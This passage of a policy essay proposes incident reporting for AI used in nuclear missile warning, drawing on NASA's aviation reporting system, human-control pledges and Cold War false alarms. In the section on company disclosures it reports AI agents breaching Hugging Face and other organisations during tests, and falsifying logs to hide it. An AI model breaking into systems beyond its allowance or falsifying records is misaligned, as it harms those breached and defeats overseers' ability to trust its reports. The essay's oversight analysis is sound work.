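NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes how the agency handles each report. Two analysts read it within five working days and look for urgent hazards. They combine reports about the same event, choose some for closer study and may telephone the reporter with questions. The reporter's name and address are on a detachable strip, which NASA stamps and returns as proof of filing without keeping a copy. Analysts then delete anything else that could identify the people involved, add the finished record to a public database and destroy the original.

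The system makes two promises to the reporter, which the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out. The FAA will not ask NASA for a report or use one to punish anybody. If it learns of a violation from another source, it may still record the violation, but it will not fine the person or suspend a licence if four conditions hold:

- the violation was inadvertent;
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence;
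- the FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years;
- the person sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of when they learned or should have learned of it.

Reports about crimes or accidents lose even the promise of confidentiality. NASA passes them to the authorities with the names still attached.

If a report reveals a hazard, analysts remove any names and send an alert to whoever can fix it. They issue the most urgent alerts as bulletins and less urgent ones as "For Your Information" notices, and discuss some of both in a monthly call with the FAA. In 2023, for example, a notice led the FAA to find that pilots' and controllers' charts gave different directions for the same holding pattern, and to arrange a correction. NASA cannot order anyone to act on an alert.

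By April 2026 the system had received over 2.3 million reports and sent more than 8,150 alerts. NASA says it now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month, though it received fewer in February. Some people file for reasons other than immunity, since AOPA reported in 2018 that about 42 per cent of reports had nothing to do with breaking rules. Protection from punishment may have mattered for the remaining majority.

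The reports cannot show how often incidents happen. According to the FAA, some people have never heard of the system, some groups are more eager to report than others, and people may not report incidents that seem minor. It therefore advises against using the reports to measure trends. For instance, reports fell by 39 per cent between 2019 and 2020, but airlines were flying far less because of the pandemic, so the fall is weak evidence of any change in safety. NASA also does not verify the reports, according to its *ASRS Database Online*.

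### What could work behind a security fence

The easiest feature to copy is having an independent body receive the reports. NASA does not let its analysts hold continuing jobs with the FAA or the airlines, and many are retired controllers, mechanics and pilots. Retired warning officers with current security clearances could do the same work for an agency outside the military chain of command. Outsiders can examine NORAD without publishing its secrets, as Congress's auditors have done and as senators did in 1980.

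Immunity from punishment could also work, at least for honest mistakes. It would protect people like the operator in Australia who set a switch wrongly in March 1980. Alarms that moved forces would probably need a formal investigation without anonymity, as aviation accidents do. Commanders might resist giving up the right to punish, but the FAA accepted that loss to get information it would not otherwise have received.

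Hiding the reporter's identity would be much harder than in aviation. Thousands of crews fly into large airports, so a report without a name could have come from any of them. Only a few people watch a particular warning screen during a shift, so a report that includes the date and the radar would almost identify the reporter. Removing those details would protect the reporter but make the report far less useful, because nobody could match it with the equipment's records. The independent agency might have to keep the details and promise not to share them with the reporter's commanders.

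Alerts can be useful even if they stay secret. If test data reached a live display at one warning site, an agency with security clearance could tell every other site within hours, at the same level of secrecy. In the United States, such an alert after November 1979 might have helped the crews who made similar errors the following March.

Aviation relies on open publication of each report to spread its lessons. A nuclear version would be least likely to keep this feature, because the reports would describe how sensors fail. Publishing yearly counts by severity, like those the Air Force released in 1984, carries much less risk. The counts would have to come from NORAD's own logs, because voluntary reports would miss too many alarms.

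## What should be reported when AI is part of a nuclear command system?

Officers should report every case in which an AI program and the people using it disagreed about whether an attack was under way, even if no alarm sounded and no forces moved. No public rule requires this. Several nuclear states have promised that humans will control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but those promises don't require anyone to keep or share records of when a program gives them wrong information.

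### What is known about AI in nuclear warning

Governments have publicly confirmed very little about using AI in nuclear command. The nearest thing to a confirmed use is Pathfinder, a machine-learning project that NORAD's commander, General Glen VanHerck, described in 2021. It combined data from air-surveillance sensors, including data that nobody had previously had time to examine. But it was meant to help spot aircraft, so it does not show that AI assesses missile warnings.

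Some plans for using AI in nuclear command are public. In October 2024 General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, said that AI could help commanders handle information and decide faster, but must never make the decisions for them. He was describing decision support, in which a program sorts, summarises or ranks information and an officer makes the decision.

States keep their warning software secret, so the lack of confirmed uses of AI is weak evidence that there are none. It is also unclear what would count as a use. Podvig pointed out in 2023 that computers already process the information people use to make nuclear decisions, and he suspects that AI differs from older software only in degree.

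### Promises of human control

On 16 November 2024 the United States and China affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) describes this as an agreement to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons, which would be a much stronger promise. The wording would allow an AI program to filter the satellite data, rank the threats and write the summary a president reads, as long as the president made the decision.

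France and Britain have promised to keep "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions", and "informing" presumably includes missile warning. The United States made a similar promise in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review. In December 2024 Congress also made it national policy that AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decisions requires human action. None of these statements includes a duty to report faults.

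The UN General Assembly first took up the subject a year later, in the resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). The Assembly demanded that states maintain human control and oversight of their nuclear command systems. It also urged nuclear-weapon states to publish policies to that effect and to tell "relevant forums" about them voluntarily, without prejudice to national security. A government could meet all of these requests without reporting any errors.

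The General Assembly adopted the resolution by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against it. Mennesson and Harjani (2026), in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, note that every nuclear-weapon state either opposed the resolution or abstained. Such resolutions do not bind states.

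Three of the nine had already made promises that the resolution quotes, so they probably objected to something other than human control. The American delegation opposed a companion resolution on military AI in general because it feared a step towards "a global governance regime", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. A government that rejects a discussion for that reason is unlikely to accept compulsory incident reports. The Observer Research Foundation's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026) also describes rivalry, and the divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states, as limits on what the resolution can achieve.

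The companion resolution led to a three-day exchange of views in Geneva in June 2026, which Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, calls the first such gathering under UN auspices. The Assembly also put AI in nuclear command on the agenda for its next session. That October, an Indian delegate told the Assembly's disarmament committee that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). La Razón's *México busca impedir que IA decida uso de armas de destrucción masiva* (2026) reports that Mexico's foreign minister made the same point in November about all weapons of mass destruction. Both statements were about who should decide to use the weapons, which is easier to agree on than what to disclose.

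The European Union's AI Act of 2024 will require makers of high-risk civilian systems to report serious incidents once that part of the law applies. But the Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so a French missile-warning program would be exempt.

| Rule or promise | Does it cover missile warning? | Does it require incident reports? |
|---|---|---|
| US-China statement, 2024 | No, only the decision to use nuclear weapons | No |
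| French and British policy | Probably, as part of "informing" decisions | No |
| US policy statements, 2022 and 2024 | Partly | No |
| General Assembly resolution, 2025 | Yes | No, though it invites voluntary information about safeguards |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | No | Only for some civilian systems |
| US-China incident channel, announced 2026 | Not settled | Not settled |

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

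Only the last row of the table might lead to notices about particular errors. The United States and China first tried to set up an emergency channel for AI in 2024, at talks in Switzerland. The Los Angeles Times, citing people who were there, reported that the Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the conversation to export controls. Officials revived the idea in May 2026 because Mythos, a powerful new model from the American company Anthropic, had alarmed both governments.

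Washington and Beijing announced the channel after President Xi's visit to the United States in September. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces both official statements. The White House promised a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", where SI stands for super intelligence, President Trump's preferred term, while the Chinese version refers to "AI incidents". The governments also agreed to a dialogue on risks and benefits, which was to meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

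Neither statement defines an incident. InfoCom, a Greek technology news site, noted that the White House had not given a starting date or explained what information each side would share. On 11 November, the Russian state agency Sputnik reported in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said the two countries "are establishing" the channel. A day later, EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) still described it as under development.

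Specialists interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* had different ideas about what the channel should carry. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected it to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. A nuclear false alarm usually wouldn't qualify, because nobody is hurt if officers dismiss it in time. His colleague Melanie Sisson thought any incident affecting nuclear command should quickly reach both countries' leaders, which would include at least some false alarms.

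Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said that each government would first need a domestic system requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents, and that the two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. That might work for a company's product, but the military would need its own reporting rule. An error inside a missile-warning centre would happen within the armed forces, and the company that supplied the software might never hear about it.

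The channel also leaves out Russia, and the 1971 agreement with Moscow would probably not apply if a program misread a signal that officers then identified.

### Podvig's argument from June 1980

In *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms*, Podvig argues that having a human in the loop "does not really guarantee anything". Officers in June 1980 had direct data from satellites and radars that showed no attack, yet they gave weight to a display of random numbers. By his timeline, NORAD reported that all was clear about three minutes after the first false display on 3 June, but the Pentagon's duty officer convened a Threat Assessment Conference 21 minutes later. On 6 June, when people already knew the system was producing errors, Strategic Air Command kept its crews on alert for 13 minutes after the officers' conference ended.

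Podvig then imagines the officers looking at an assessment from a sophisticated AI program. They could have called NORAD to check, but that might not have settled anything if nobody there knew how the program had reached its answer. He thinks it might have helped if their checklist had let them say that they didn't trust the display and had no idea why it was behaving as it was.

He doubts that the type of technology matters much, and thinks the design of the command network and the assumptions behind its procedures matter more. If planners assume an attack could come at any minute, that assumption will shape both the checklists and the judgement of the people who use them.

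He is persuasive about procedures, but his comparison understates the difference AI could make. The false numbers of June 1980 were fairly easy to doubt because they kept changing and differed from one command post to the next. An AI program could turn a similar error into a clear and consistent assessment, and if every post used the same program, they might all receive the same wrong answer. Officers would then have fewer clues that something was wrong, and so less reason to write anything down.

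### Errors that raise no alarm

A historian can find a Cold War false alarm because somebody held a conference, started an engine or wrote a memo. An AI error might not lead to any of these. If a program ranks a harmless track at the top of an officer's list, she may check it, reject it and move on. She may also never find out that the program left an important detail out of a summary.

Filters can also hide a decline in a radar's accuracy. Suppose a radar detects 1,000 harmless objects a year that look like missiles, and a program removes 99 per cent of them, so officers see ten. Later the radar deteriorates and detects 2,000 such objects, but an updated program removes 99.5 per cent of them, so officers still see ten. The number in their log stays the same even though the radar now makes twice as many mistakes.

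The solution is to keep the signals that the filter removes and have people check some of them. Test launches could help. Russia announces its long-range missile launches in advance under the 1988 agreement, so American officers know roughly when a real missile should appear. If the filter discards the missile's signal as harmless, they have found a serious error.

A reporting rule for AI therefore needs triggers that do not depend on an alarm. Four would cover most of the cases described here:

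- the program indicated an attack and people rejected its assessment;
- people or another sensor found a possible threat that the program had discarded or ranked low;
- the program failed to recognise a launch that officers knew was real;
- its assessments changed after an update and nobody could explain why.

### Faults that nobody can repeat

Investigators might be unable to reproduce an AI error, as happened at NORAD in 1979 and 1980, but for different reasons. Engineers may have replaced the program with a newer version by the time anyone investigates. Some programs, including those based on large language models, can also give different answers to the same question because they generate text partly at random.

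An investigator would need the exact version of the program, its settings and instructions, the data it received and the answer it gave. She could then rerun the case many times. If the error occurs in 3 per cent of runs, a single test would probably miss it, but 100 tests would have about a 95 per cent chance of producing it at least once. Even if she couldn't explain the error, she would know how often to expect it in those conditions.

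The record should include any confidence score, though a high score is weak evidence that an assessment is right. Petrov recalled in the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013) that the Soviet computer rated the reliability of its 1983 warning as "highest". The alert had passed 28 or 29 levels of checking, and he grew suspicious partly because it was so strong and clear. Investigators would want to know which of those checks used the same satellite data, since repeating a check on a bad signal adds little assurance.

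Investigators faulted Petrov over his logbook, but an officer with minutes to decide whether an attack is real should not also have to write the main record. Equipment can save the data and times automatically, so the officer only has to add afterward what they believed and why.

### How AI companies disclosed their own incidents

Several AI companies had to disclose serious errors by their systems in 2026. None of the incidents below involved nuclear forces, but they give some idea of how soon outsiders hear about an AI fault, and from whom.

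The best-documented case is the breach of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. VOA, citing Reuters, says nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into the site during a safety exercise. An agent is an AI program that can carry out a series of actions by itself. The dates below come from OpenAI's August 2026 technical report and Fortune's coverage.

| Stage | Date in 2026 | Days after the breach ended |
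|---|---|---|
| The breach | 11 to 13 July | 0 |
| Hugging Face discloses it | 16 July | 3 |
| OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible | 20 July | 7 |
| OpenAI and outside researchers publish detailed reports | 26 August | 44 |

OpenAI connected the breach with its own agents four days after the victim announced it. Similarly, in June 1980, other command posts saw the phantom missiles, but NORAD could not see what its computer was sending. A reporting system for nuclear warning should therefore accept reports from the people who receive an AI program's output as well as those who run the program.

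Anthropic took longer to publish an account of its incidents. According to Anadolu Agency, the company announced on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during tests dating back to April, at least three months after the earliest. VOA reports that, in another case, Australia said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Like the first statement about Hugging Face, this one came from the party that had been breached.

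An AI error in a warning centre would usually harm nobody outside the command who could make it public. If a program reports a missile that is not there and an officer rejects the report, only the command posts are affected. Nuclear commands would therefore not face the pressure that made some of the company incidents public, and they would have to be required to report such errors.

The Hugging Face agents also tried to hide what they had done by falsifying logs, according to VOA. A program that summarises radar data would not normally be able to do that. Even so, its behaviour should be recorded on separate equipment that the program cannot change.

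### A public database with a Soviet alarm in it

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures to which anyone may submit reports, already includes Petrov's 1983 alarm under the title "Nuclear False Alarm". The entry is useful because it treats the event as a failure of automated judgement, although few people would call the Soviet satellite software AI today.

The database relies largely on published reports. The reports attached to this entry include the BBC article and a copy of Wikipedia's *1983 Soviet nuclear false alarm incident* (2003). If the database had existed in 1983, it could not have included the alarm for another nine years.

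A public database also repeats the mistakes in its sources. The Wikipedia text describes Soviet retaliation as immediate and compulsory once the system had detected missiles, whereas Podvig's research indicates that the General Staff would have waited for confirmation. Such a database can collect what has already been disclosed, but someone with access to the original records has to supply the rest.

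### An invented case

Suppose a command post uses an AI program to combine satellite and radar data. A satellite detects heat from a burning ship, and a radar tracks a piece of an old rocket falling out of orbit. The program wrongly connects the two. It displays a warning at the top of the duty officer's list that a submarine has probably launched one missile, with a confidence of 94 per cent.

She rings the radar site, where the crew can see that the object is coming down from orbit. At 2:14 she marks the warning as false. She does not call a conference, and no aircraft move. Engineers had updated the program the previous afternoon.

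During the Cold War an event this small would probably have left no trace. Under the triggers above it would leave the following record.

| Part of the record | What it would contain |
|---|---|
| Times | When the warning appeared, when the officer rang the radar site and when she rejected the warning |
| Program | The exact version, its settings and instructions, and the date of the last update |
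| Data received | Satellite and radar data from the previous half hour, including signals that the filter had removed |
| Output | The wording, ranking and confidence score exactly as the officer saw them |
| Human judgement | What she believed at first, and which evidence changed her mind |
| Spread | Every other post that received the warning, and any action by military forces |
| Cause | The investigators' explanation and how sure they are of it |
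| Repeat tests | How many times they ran the case again, and how often the error came back |

The entry for the cause should state any uncertainty about it. The published explanation of the Mount Hebo alarm left that uncertainty out. If investigators change their minds, the record should show when, and what new evidence they had.

Within an hour, every command post that uses the same version of the program should receive a short warning about the error, at the same level of secrecy. The engineers should save a copy of the faulty version before they change anything. They should test that copy away from the live system, which NORAD failed to do in June 1980. Meanwhile, the commander can go back to the previous version.

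In this case, no foreign government needs to be told within the hour, because the officer settled the question in four minutes and no forces moved. That would change if bomber crews had started their engines, or if the warning were still unexplained after, say, 15 minutes, because another country might then be watching the reaction and wondering what had caused it.

**Within a month**, the full record should go to an independent body outside the chain of command, with staff cleared to read it. They could look for the same error at other sites and check whether the update caused it. The responsible committees of Congress, or of another country's parliament, should get a secret summary. The company that wrote the program should get enough information to fix it, particularly if other customers use the same model.

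After ten years, the public should receive a page giving the date and cause of the error, how long it lasted, how far the warning went and what changed afterwards. The ten-year delay is a matter of judgement, but by then most software will have changed several times, and many of the people involved will still be alive to correct the account. Yearly totals of such errors could be published much sooner.

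Reports must be published when the ten years end, not just reviewed, because some Cold War papers stayed secret for years after their review dates. An official who wants to keep a report secret for longer should have to give the independent body written reasons and set a new publication date.

### Would reports do more harm than good?

There is a better reason to keep weaknesses secret in AI than there was for many older faults. An enemy could not make a chip in Colorado fail again just by knowing that it had failed. But if an enemy knew exactly which combination of signals misled an AI program, they might be able to recreate it, either to cause a false alarm or to hide a real attack. The weakness might also survive several updates if each new version was trained on similar data.

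This is a good reason to keep the inputs and the exact version secret, perhaps for much longer than ten years, but not to hide that an error happened. Nobody is known to have used NORAD's conference totals, or the Senate's public report, against the warning system.

A second objection is that compulsory reports could make people less honest. If an officer has to explain herself every time she rejects an AI program's warning, but not when she accepts one, she has a small reason to agree with the program. That would weaken the human judgement that governments have promised to protect.

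Automatic records would remove some of this burden. The independent body could also examine a random sample of cases in which officers agreed with the program, so that officers who disagreed were not the only ones questioned. The sample could also reveal cases in which an officer agreed with a wrong assessment, which reports of disagreement would miss. Officers would need protection from punishment for honest mistakes, as pilots have when they report to NASA.

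The hardest objection concerns how adversaries would react. If Washington told Beijing that an American AI program had just mistakenly reported a Chinese missile, Chinese leaders might worry that the next error would lead to a launch. In a crisis, they might suspect a trick or read the message as a threat. Triolo told VOA that an incident channel could still be useful when tensions are high, but that its survival would depend on how well it protected sensitive information.

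Saying too little can also alarm an adversary when forces have visibly moved, as Brezhnev's 1979 protest suggests. A short private message explaining why aircraft moved and confirming that they are returning to normal would reveal little that the other side could not already see.

Such a message would be easier to believe if the recipient had received others before. Officers in Washington and Moscow are already used to each other's launch notices. Washington and Beijing could start by exchanging routine test messages and reports of minor incidents in calm periods. A duty officer who received an urgent message would then at least recognise the form and know whom to call.
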